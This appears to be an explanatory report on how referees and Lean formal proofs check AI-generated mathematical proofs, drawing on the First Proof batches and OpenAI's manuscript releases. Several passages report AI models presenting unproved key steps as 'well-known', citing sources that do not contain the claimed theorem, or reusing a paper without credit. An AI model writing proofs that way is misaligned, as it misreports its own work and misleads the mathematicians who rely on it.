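Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt per problem. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call existing models many times to write and check a proof. One harness, ProofCouncil, came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the other two came from UCLA and Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and could write up to 12 pages per problem. ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

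The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees, assigning more to solutions that looked intricate. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. As at a journal, they could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it. A verdict of essentially flawless or minor revisions counted as a pass.

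Some referees weren't sure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. Abouzaid and colleagues told them to imagine that a mathematician in the field would repair the error. The revision was minor if the referee was so confident of the repair that nobody would need to review it, and major otherwise.

This test separates a proof with a harmless gap from one whose gap might contain the whole difficulty of the problem. A proof can pass and still have errors, much like Kong and colleagues' recoverable ones. The verdict depends partly on what the referee knows, because an expert who sees the repair at once will call a gap minor when a less experienced referee would want to check it.

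A correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. Gilbert had expected a stricter standard. Before the tests, she wrote in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the proofs would have to get their citations right. Two solutions to a problem about Möbius bands closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, even using the same letters as labels, but didn't cite it. One referee complained that his own paper was missing from the citations. Both solutions passed, although the editors thought human authors would have been accused of plagiarism.

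### How often the referees disagreed

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists 100 recommendations by the referees, covering all 39 solutions. On nine solutions, referees chose different verdicts from the four available. For two of these nine, both on the first problem, Abouzaid and colleagues instead describe the referees as unanimous in asking for minor revisions. The other seven are:

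| Problem and system | Referees' verdicts | Editors' decision | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ProofCouncil | Flawless, minor | Minor | Confusing wording |
| 4, ProofCouncil | Major, reject | Reject | Openly partial solution |
| 7, ProofCouncil | Flawless, flawless, minor | Flawless | Unusual terminology |
| 7, UCLA | Minor, minor, major | Minor | Excessive length, undefined term |
| 7, OpenAI | Flawless, minor, minor | Flawless | Method left largely unstated |
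| 7, Princeton | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor | Incorrect notation, odd wording |
| 8, ProofCouncil | Major, major, reject | Reject | Unproved key claim |

The referees disagreed about whether to pass only one solution, the UCLA solution to problem 7. Counting every pair of referees for each solution, 81 of 83 pairs (98%) agreed on whether it should pass. In the Open Proof Corpus, two olympiad judges gave the same verdict on 90.4% of proofs.

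The referees had some advantages that may explain the difference. They were in the same room, and judging by their comments, at least some had read the human proof. Many of the failures were also obvious. Princeton's system, which had software faults, failed on nine of ten problems. Several solutions by different systems were explicitly incomplete or were attempts to prove the opposite of the right answer.

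Referees also disagreed about errors in solutions they agreed should pass. Of the 17 solutions that passed, eight had at least one referee who reported a mathematical error or gap and another who reported none. Only one solution drew such a report from every referee. Some of these reports may have been false alarms. For example, in UCLA's solution to the Möbius problem, the step that one referee found unclear follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. But if even half of the reported gaps were real, individual experts regularly overlooked small ones, and a journal that relied on a single referee would miss them too.

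The editors did not simply follow the majority of referees. OpenAI's and Princeton's solutions to problem 7 received the same three recommendations, but the editors rated one essentially flawless and the other in need of minor revisions. On problem 8, two of three referees thought ProofCouncil's solution could be repaired with major revisions, but the editors rejected it. The solution depended on a claim about matroids, structures that generalize the idea of linear independence. For this claim, it cited one source that proves only a special case and another that is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. All three had found the gap but disagreed about how much of the rest of the argument could be saved.

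Nobody checked the referees against an independent gold label, so their catch rate is unknown.

### The step that gets one paragraph

The referees often found proofs that handled the routine steps meticulously but merely asserted the hardest step or gave a wrong citation for it. OpenAI's solution to the matroid problem was generally clear and covered easy material at length. For the crucial step, it gave one vague paragraph, appealed to standard arguments that were not enough, and cited several important books and papers unrelated to the claim.

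Problem 4 is about how much maps between four-dimensional boxes stretch areas. OpenAI's model deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author. The theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove, and it isn't in Guth's paper. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could have discovered that it was missing by looking up the cited proposition.

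Other false citations take more knowledge to catch. Problem 5 asks whether a certain random process has at most one long-run distribution. OpenAI's solution cited a result as if it held from every starting point, when it holds only from *almost* every one. The exceptions are negligible for many purposes, but here they were the central difficulty, described in the solution itself as the "key point". All three referees rejected the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

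Schmitt and colleagues also noticed that the flawed proofs in their collection often contain a single false claim or simplifying assumption that makes the problem much easier, which the model confidently presents as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, so agreement between two models' proofs may lead a reader to trust both without good reason.

This pattern makes it riskier to check only a sample of the steps. Suppose a 40-step proof has a 50% chance of being flawed, and a reader checks 10 randomly chosen steps without making a mistake. If a flawed proof has four false steps, the sample misses all of them 30% of the time, so finding no errors lowers the chance that the proof is flawed from 50% to 23%. If a flawed proof has one false step, the sample misses it 75% of the time, and finding no errors lowers the chance only to 43%.

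Few people sample at random, though. Weaker readers tend to pick the steps they can follow, which are the routine ones. If the error is always in the hard step, checking 10 routine steps leaves the chance of a flaw at 50%, but the reader will probably feel more confident. Such a reader would have stayed confident through most of Princeton's solution to problem 6. The referees found no mathematical errors in it until an unjustified claim near the end, on which the conclusion that the problem was solved depended.

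A referee can use limited time better by finding the hardest claim and reading its justification first. Identifying that claim usually takes an expert, but a non-specialist can look for sudden brevity, steps labelled standard, and citations with no explanation of how the cited paper applies. They can then look up the paper, but may still be unable to recognize that a theorem's conditions don't hold.

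Reading only a proof's summary can also mislead. Midway through ProofCouncil's solution to the first problem, a passage outlines how the proof will be finished. One referee called this outline misleading at best and possibly false, but all the technical details were correct and the referee rated the solution essentially flawless. A reader who relied on the outline might have rejected a correct proof.

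Correct proofs could also be hard to check in small pieces. All three referees accepted UCLA's solution to problem 6, which concerns grids of points built from trees, but one warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". OpenAI's solution to problem 7 identified the standard method it was using only by one passing word near the end, which made the computation hard to verify. None of the solutions to that problem or the Möbius problem included a figure, although mathematicians in those fields expect one. Dividing these proofs into numbered steps would not have supplied the missing explanations.

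### Separate scores for correctness, writing and credit

In the second batch, a single verdict covered several kinds of complaint, so "minor revisions" could mean that a proof had a small error or that it was correct but failed to cite anyone. In the third batch, in October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University for two days to judge anonymous solutions from five systems.

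Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. Giving no answer scored 0, so a system could score higher by leaving a problem unanswered than by submitting a wrong proof. Anthropic's system, Siege, left five problems unanswered, and three of its five submissions were correct.

Referees now scored correctness, citations and exposition separately, so a referee who disliked the writing could give it a low score without affecting the verdict on the mathematics. These scores could differ widely. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on the same model, solved nine and had adequate citations in seven, but about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

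The main results are averages over the referees, but the individual reports are public, so someone could count the disagreements as in the second batch. The two batches use different scales, though.

Refereeing now costs far more than producing the proofs. The table shows what each system spent on computing:

| System | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | $117 for ten solutions | $36 for ten |
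| ProofCouncil | $3,186 for nine | $1,888 for ten |
| UCLA | $4,799 for ten | did not take part |
| Princeton | $1,014 for ten (estimated) | did not take part |

GPT-6 Astra's solutions therefore cost $3.60 each on average. In the second batch, 30 referees met for two days, which is 60 person-days, or about a day and a half of expert time for each of the 39 solutions. This figure is rough because some referees may have finished early and others may have worked outside the meeting. It also leaves out the time organizers spent finding and inviting referees. The referees received modest research funding, but Abouzaid and colleagues don't give the amount.

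### Letting a model read first

The usual response to such a shortage is to screen the proofs before they reach specialists. Feng, Trinh and colleagues did this in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), after running Aletheia, a Google system built on Gemini, on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that an online catalogue listed as open. A model checked the proofs first and passed 212. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the problem's area, then picked out the promising ones for specialists to examine closely.

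| Outcome of human checking | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct and relevant | 13 |
| No clear verdict, for instance because the question was open-ended | 12 |

The automatic check spared people from reading 488 answers, but about two thirds of the answers it passed were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 had sound logic but rested on misreadings of the problems. Many of these were trivial answers to loosely worded questions, and recognizing that takes some knowledge of what Erdős was asking.

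Eight of the 13 problems with a correct and relevant answer had already been solved in the literature, and the other five solutions seemed to be new. Feng and colleagues found it difficult to search for earlier solutions, and warned that a model could reproduce a published argument without citing the source.

Screening proofs in stages reveals only the mistakes that reach the next reader. The 137 flawed proofs show how often the model accepted bad work, but the results don't show how many correct proofs it rejected. Nonspecialists who read quickly may also have rejected some, as the second graders did in IMProofBench. When almost every candidate is wrong, losing a few correct proofs may be acceptable if it saves specialists' time, but it would be a poor policy for a journal.

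It also matters whether a model screens its own claims or a separate session does. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a test on First Proof's second-batch problems in which AI workers reviewed their own intermediate claims and rejected only 3 of 831. A separate verifier, using the same underlying model in a fresh session, then reviewed 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. The researchers did not choose all 206 at random, so the true share of bad claims could be higher or lower. No person checked the 20 rejections, so some may have been false alarms.

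## Errors that got past human checkers, and what caught them

On February 14, 2026, OpenAI published proofs for all ten problems in the first batch of First Proof. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues believed six of the proofs had "a high chance of being correct". By the time Scientific American published *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

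On February 20, OpenAI changed its verdict on the proof for problem 2 from likely correct to incorrect. It cited the organizers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, but did not describe the flaw. It still thought the proofs for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were probably correct.

Before OpenAI published the proofs, experts commented on some of them, and OpenAI's staff then asked the model to expand or clarify parts of those proofs. The staff also had the model and ChatGPT go back and forth to verify the proofs and improve the writing. For some problems, they used human judgment to choose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI called the effort a fast sprint.

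A flawed proof is more likely to get through when the reader chooses among several attempts. Suppose a reader catches 80% of flawed proofs and publishes an attempt that passes. A single flawed attempt has a 20% chance of passing. If the model writes three flawed attempts and the reader judges each independently, the chance that the reader publishes one of them is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

James R. Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that many of the team were familiar with the fields that problems 4 and 6 came from. Both proofs stayed on OpenAI's list of proofs that were likely correct. This fits the idea that people check best in fields they know, although two proofs are too few to show it.

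The organizers had already solved the problems, so they could compare each attempt with a proof they trusted, which someone checking a proof of an open problem can't do.

### One sign error, three withdrawals

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. Less than a day later, it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three, an algebraic geometry paper, is dated September 18, so the error probably went unnoticed for more than two weeks before the release.

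It isn't clear that anyone had read these three manuscripts closely. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues". The manuscripts were at different stages of verification. The withdrawals may therefore be better evidence of how little checking OpenAI had done than of what a careful reader would miss.

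*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs by October 10, and that such repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. Including the withdrawals, 17 of 722 manuscripts (2.4%) were withdrawn or repaired in four days.

A Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, but many of the manuscripts had none. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, says that 300 main results were formalized in Lean, out of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals. The widely repeated 42% comes from these figures. There are almost twice as many manuscripts as problems, so the share of problems with a Lean proof may not be 42%.

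Errors can also spread between papers. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. A specialist could check all 62 pages without finding a mistake and still not know whether the theorem is true.

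### Prose proofs alongside Lean proofs

Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a 249-page manuscript, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

A Lean proof and a prose proof of the same theorem are separate texts, and checking one does not check the other. If a writer states a lemma's condition correctly in Lean but reverses it in the prose, the theorem still has a complete Lean proof, but someone who learns the method from the prose or adapts the lemma for another problem could repeat the mistake. A reversed condition is easy to miss because the sentence still contains all the right quantities, as in the olympiad proof that used T ≥ 3 where it needed T ≤ 3.

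Other researchers are already citing the manuscript. Its sixth chapter is about games in which two players answer a referee's questions without talking to each other, though they may share entangled quantum particles. If the players can't win a single game with certainty, their chance of winning every copy should shrink quickly as they play more copies at once. This is hard to prove because the players can coordinate their answers across the copies.

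*Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026) cites the OpenAI chapter and proves a result of this kind.

### What a Lean check leaves to people

Lean checks every inference in a complete proof, so nobody has to search it for wrong signs, reversed conditions or missing cases. A writer can leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of a proof, but a simple search finds these gaps. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's August release contained none.

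People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author intended, but this usually takes much less reading. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the August release lists its twelve main results, with the exact location of each in the code and the axioms it uses. A reader comparing the formal results with the claims therefore starts with twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

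But one wrong symbol in a statement can make the whole proof worthless. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. In other words, however large a number N you choose, there is a larger prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. Someone might write this in Lean as

`∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime)`

The symbols ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there exists", ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 up, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if ... then". The line therefore means that for every N there is a number p such that *if* p is larger than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. The number 3 always works, because 3 and 5 are prime whatever N is. Lean will correctly accept this short proof because the statement is true, but the statement doesn't imply that there are infinitely many such primes.

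The correct version replaces the arrow with ∧, so that p has to be larger than N *and* start a pair of primes:

`∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime`

A reader can catch the mistake by trying a specific value of N. For N = 1,000, the conjecture requires a pair of primes above 1,000, but the first formal statement allows the answer 3. Someone who knows school mathematics could do this test once the symbols were explained.

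Definitions can hide the same kind of mistake. In Lean, subtraction on whole numbers of type ℕ never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If someone defines two numbers to be equal when x − y = 0, then 3 and 5 count as equal. A mathematician who has never used Lean would probably approve this definition. An experienced Lean programmer would spot the problem, but might not know that the formal statement of a famous conjecture leaves out a property the groups must have. The check takes both kinds of knowledge, so the two people may have to work together.

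How hard it is to check a formal statement against the original problem depends on how much of the statement is new. OpenAI's October release includes a 199-page paper with a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a trick. A number theorist who can read basic Lean could check the statement quickly. As of October 10, though, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements across the release matched the original problems.

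### A certificate for part of a paper

A formal statement can also be accurate but cover less than the paper claims. Another of the October results is about sums of group elements with coefficients, which add and multiply much like polynomials. Irving Kaplansky had conjectured that if two of these sums satisfy ab = 1, then ba = 1, but OpenAI's model constructed a counterexample.

An earlier theorem implies that the group in this counterexample is not *sofic*, which roughly means that permutations of finite sets can't approximate it well. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the Lean statement does not include this second conclusion. The repository also had no formal proof for a companion paper about torsion-free groups, in which no element except the identity gives the identity when repeatedly multiplied by itself. Anyone who saw a "Lean" label beside the result could easily assume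 that Lean had checked the second conclusion and the companion paper too.

Authors can make this easier to check. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table that matches its theorems with their formal versions and describes any differences. The main theorem is formalized as stated. Another theorem is formalized in a different form that doesn't need one of the paper's lemmas, so that lemma has no Lean proof. One definition requires every point of a network to have at least 7 connections in the formal version, but only 5 in the paper. This difference is harmless because every point in the paper's random networks has more than 7.

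A non-specialist can see from such a table that two numbers differ, but confirming that the difference doesn't matter requires understanding the construction. Someone also has to check that the table is accurate.

### An objection to a Lean proof

Even a reader who checks the code line by line can be wrong about what it proves. The August release contained a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes. Every group has an associated algebra, and very different groups sometimes have the same one. Connes conjectured that this never happens if the group has two properties, ICC and property (T). To refute the conjecture, OpenAI needed different groups with both properties and the same algebra.

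The next day, J. L. Nielsen, who works on topological physics at the University of Kansas, published a paper arguing that the counterexample failed. The Chinese journalist 梦晨 (2026) reported in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* that Nielsen had traced all 37,000 lines of the Lean code and matched each object with the mathematics it was supposed to represent. He concluded that one of the groups had neither property.

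Part of Nielsen's argument concerns whether OpenAI's group is ICC ("infinite conjugacy classes"), meaning that for every element x except the identity, gxg⁻¹ takes infinitely many values as g runs through the group. If any x other than the identity commutes with everything, gxg⁻¹ is always x, so the group is not ICC. Nielsen argued that OpenAI's group contained such elements. He also argued that the Lean lemmas about ICC did not directly cover them, because the lemmas dealt with a transformed version of the group.

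He suggested three possible explanations:

- The code defined property (T) differently from the original definition.
- The proof covered only part of the group.
- The group in the code was not the one in the accompanying document.

Nielsen wrote his objections in Lean too, and that code also passed the computer's check. Unless Lean or its axioms are inconsistent, nobody can use Lean to prove that a group both has and lacks the same property. If both sides' code is sound, the two sides must be using different groups or different definitions, and people have to work out which ones match the conjecture.

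The objection was probably wrong. *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity* (2026), which contains a separate counterexample to the conjecture, describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties. So a reader can work hard on the translation between mathematics and Lean and still reject a sound result, as the less specialized graders in IMProofBench sometimes did with sound proofs.

Some other formal statements really did fail to match their intended meaning. 梦晨 also reports an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems that produced 4,833 findings, including false statements, unreliable axioms and theorems that were true only because their conditions could never hold. All had passed the computer's check. One statement can have several faults, and some may be minor, so the number of findings isn't an error rate.

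Nobody seems to have measured how often people with different training catch a faulty formal statement, though it would be fairly easy to do. Researchers could change one symbol or definition in some statements, leave others unchanged, and ask number theorists, Lean programmers and students to compare them all with the original problems.

### Why the failures don't give an error rate

The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts from the October release are those in which someone had found a fault within four days. This count doesn't measure how many manuscripts in the release were wrong, and it can't give a catch rate without the number of flawed manuscripts that people had read and accepted.

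Famous results get more attention. Within days of the October release, someone outside OpenAI had repeated the computer check of the zeta result. A manuscript on an obscure problem may have had no outside reader by then, so the lack of a correction is little evidence that it is correct. Important results can look less reliable than neglected ones because more people look for their errors.

A list of cases from 2026 also can't include errors that take years to find. Mathematicians took about half a century to notice the false step in Noel Baker's paper. The known errors in OpenAI's proofs took days or weeks to find, partly because any that take longer haven't been found yet.

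When most attempts fail, even a very good checker can let through many errors, unless each result has a Lean proof with a correct statement. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372. If the model had written a flawed proof for each of the other 3,600 or so, and the check before release had wrongly passed 1% of them, about 36 would have got through. That is roughly a tenth of a release of this size. The 1% is only an assumption.

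### Results that held up

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model answered Paul Erdős's 1946 question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed positive δ. Before announcing the proof, OpenAI sent it privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

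Sawin's improvement is another reason to trust the result. A mathematician who wants to extend a proof has to understand why it works, and may notice faults that someone who only checks each line would miss.

*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) covers the August release, including its chapter on non-sofic groups. Reviewers reported no substantive error in that chapter, although one stressed that readers must match the conventions of the theorems the chapter borrows and keep track of several interdependent parameters. Francesco Fournier-Facio then used the same technical criterion to construct a different kind of non-sofic group. Such work requires active engagement with the construction, but it is not a fully independent check, because a fault in the shared criterion would affect both results.

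A second proof by a different route protects against errors that checkers miss. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, independent work has also shown Connes's conjecture to be false, so the refutation no longer depends on OpenAI's argument alone. OpenAI claims an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra, while the independent work supplies only a pair. One pair is enough to refute the conjecture, but for the stronger claim readers still depend on OpenAI's Lean proof and on people who can check what it states.
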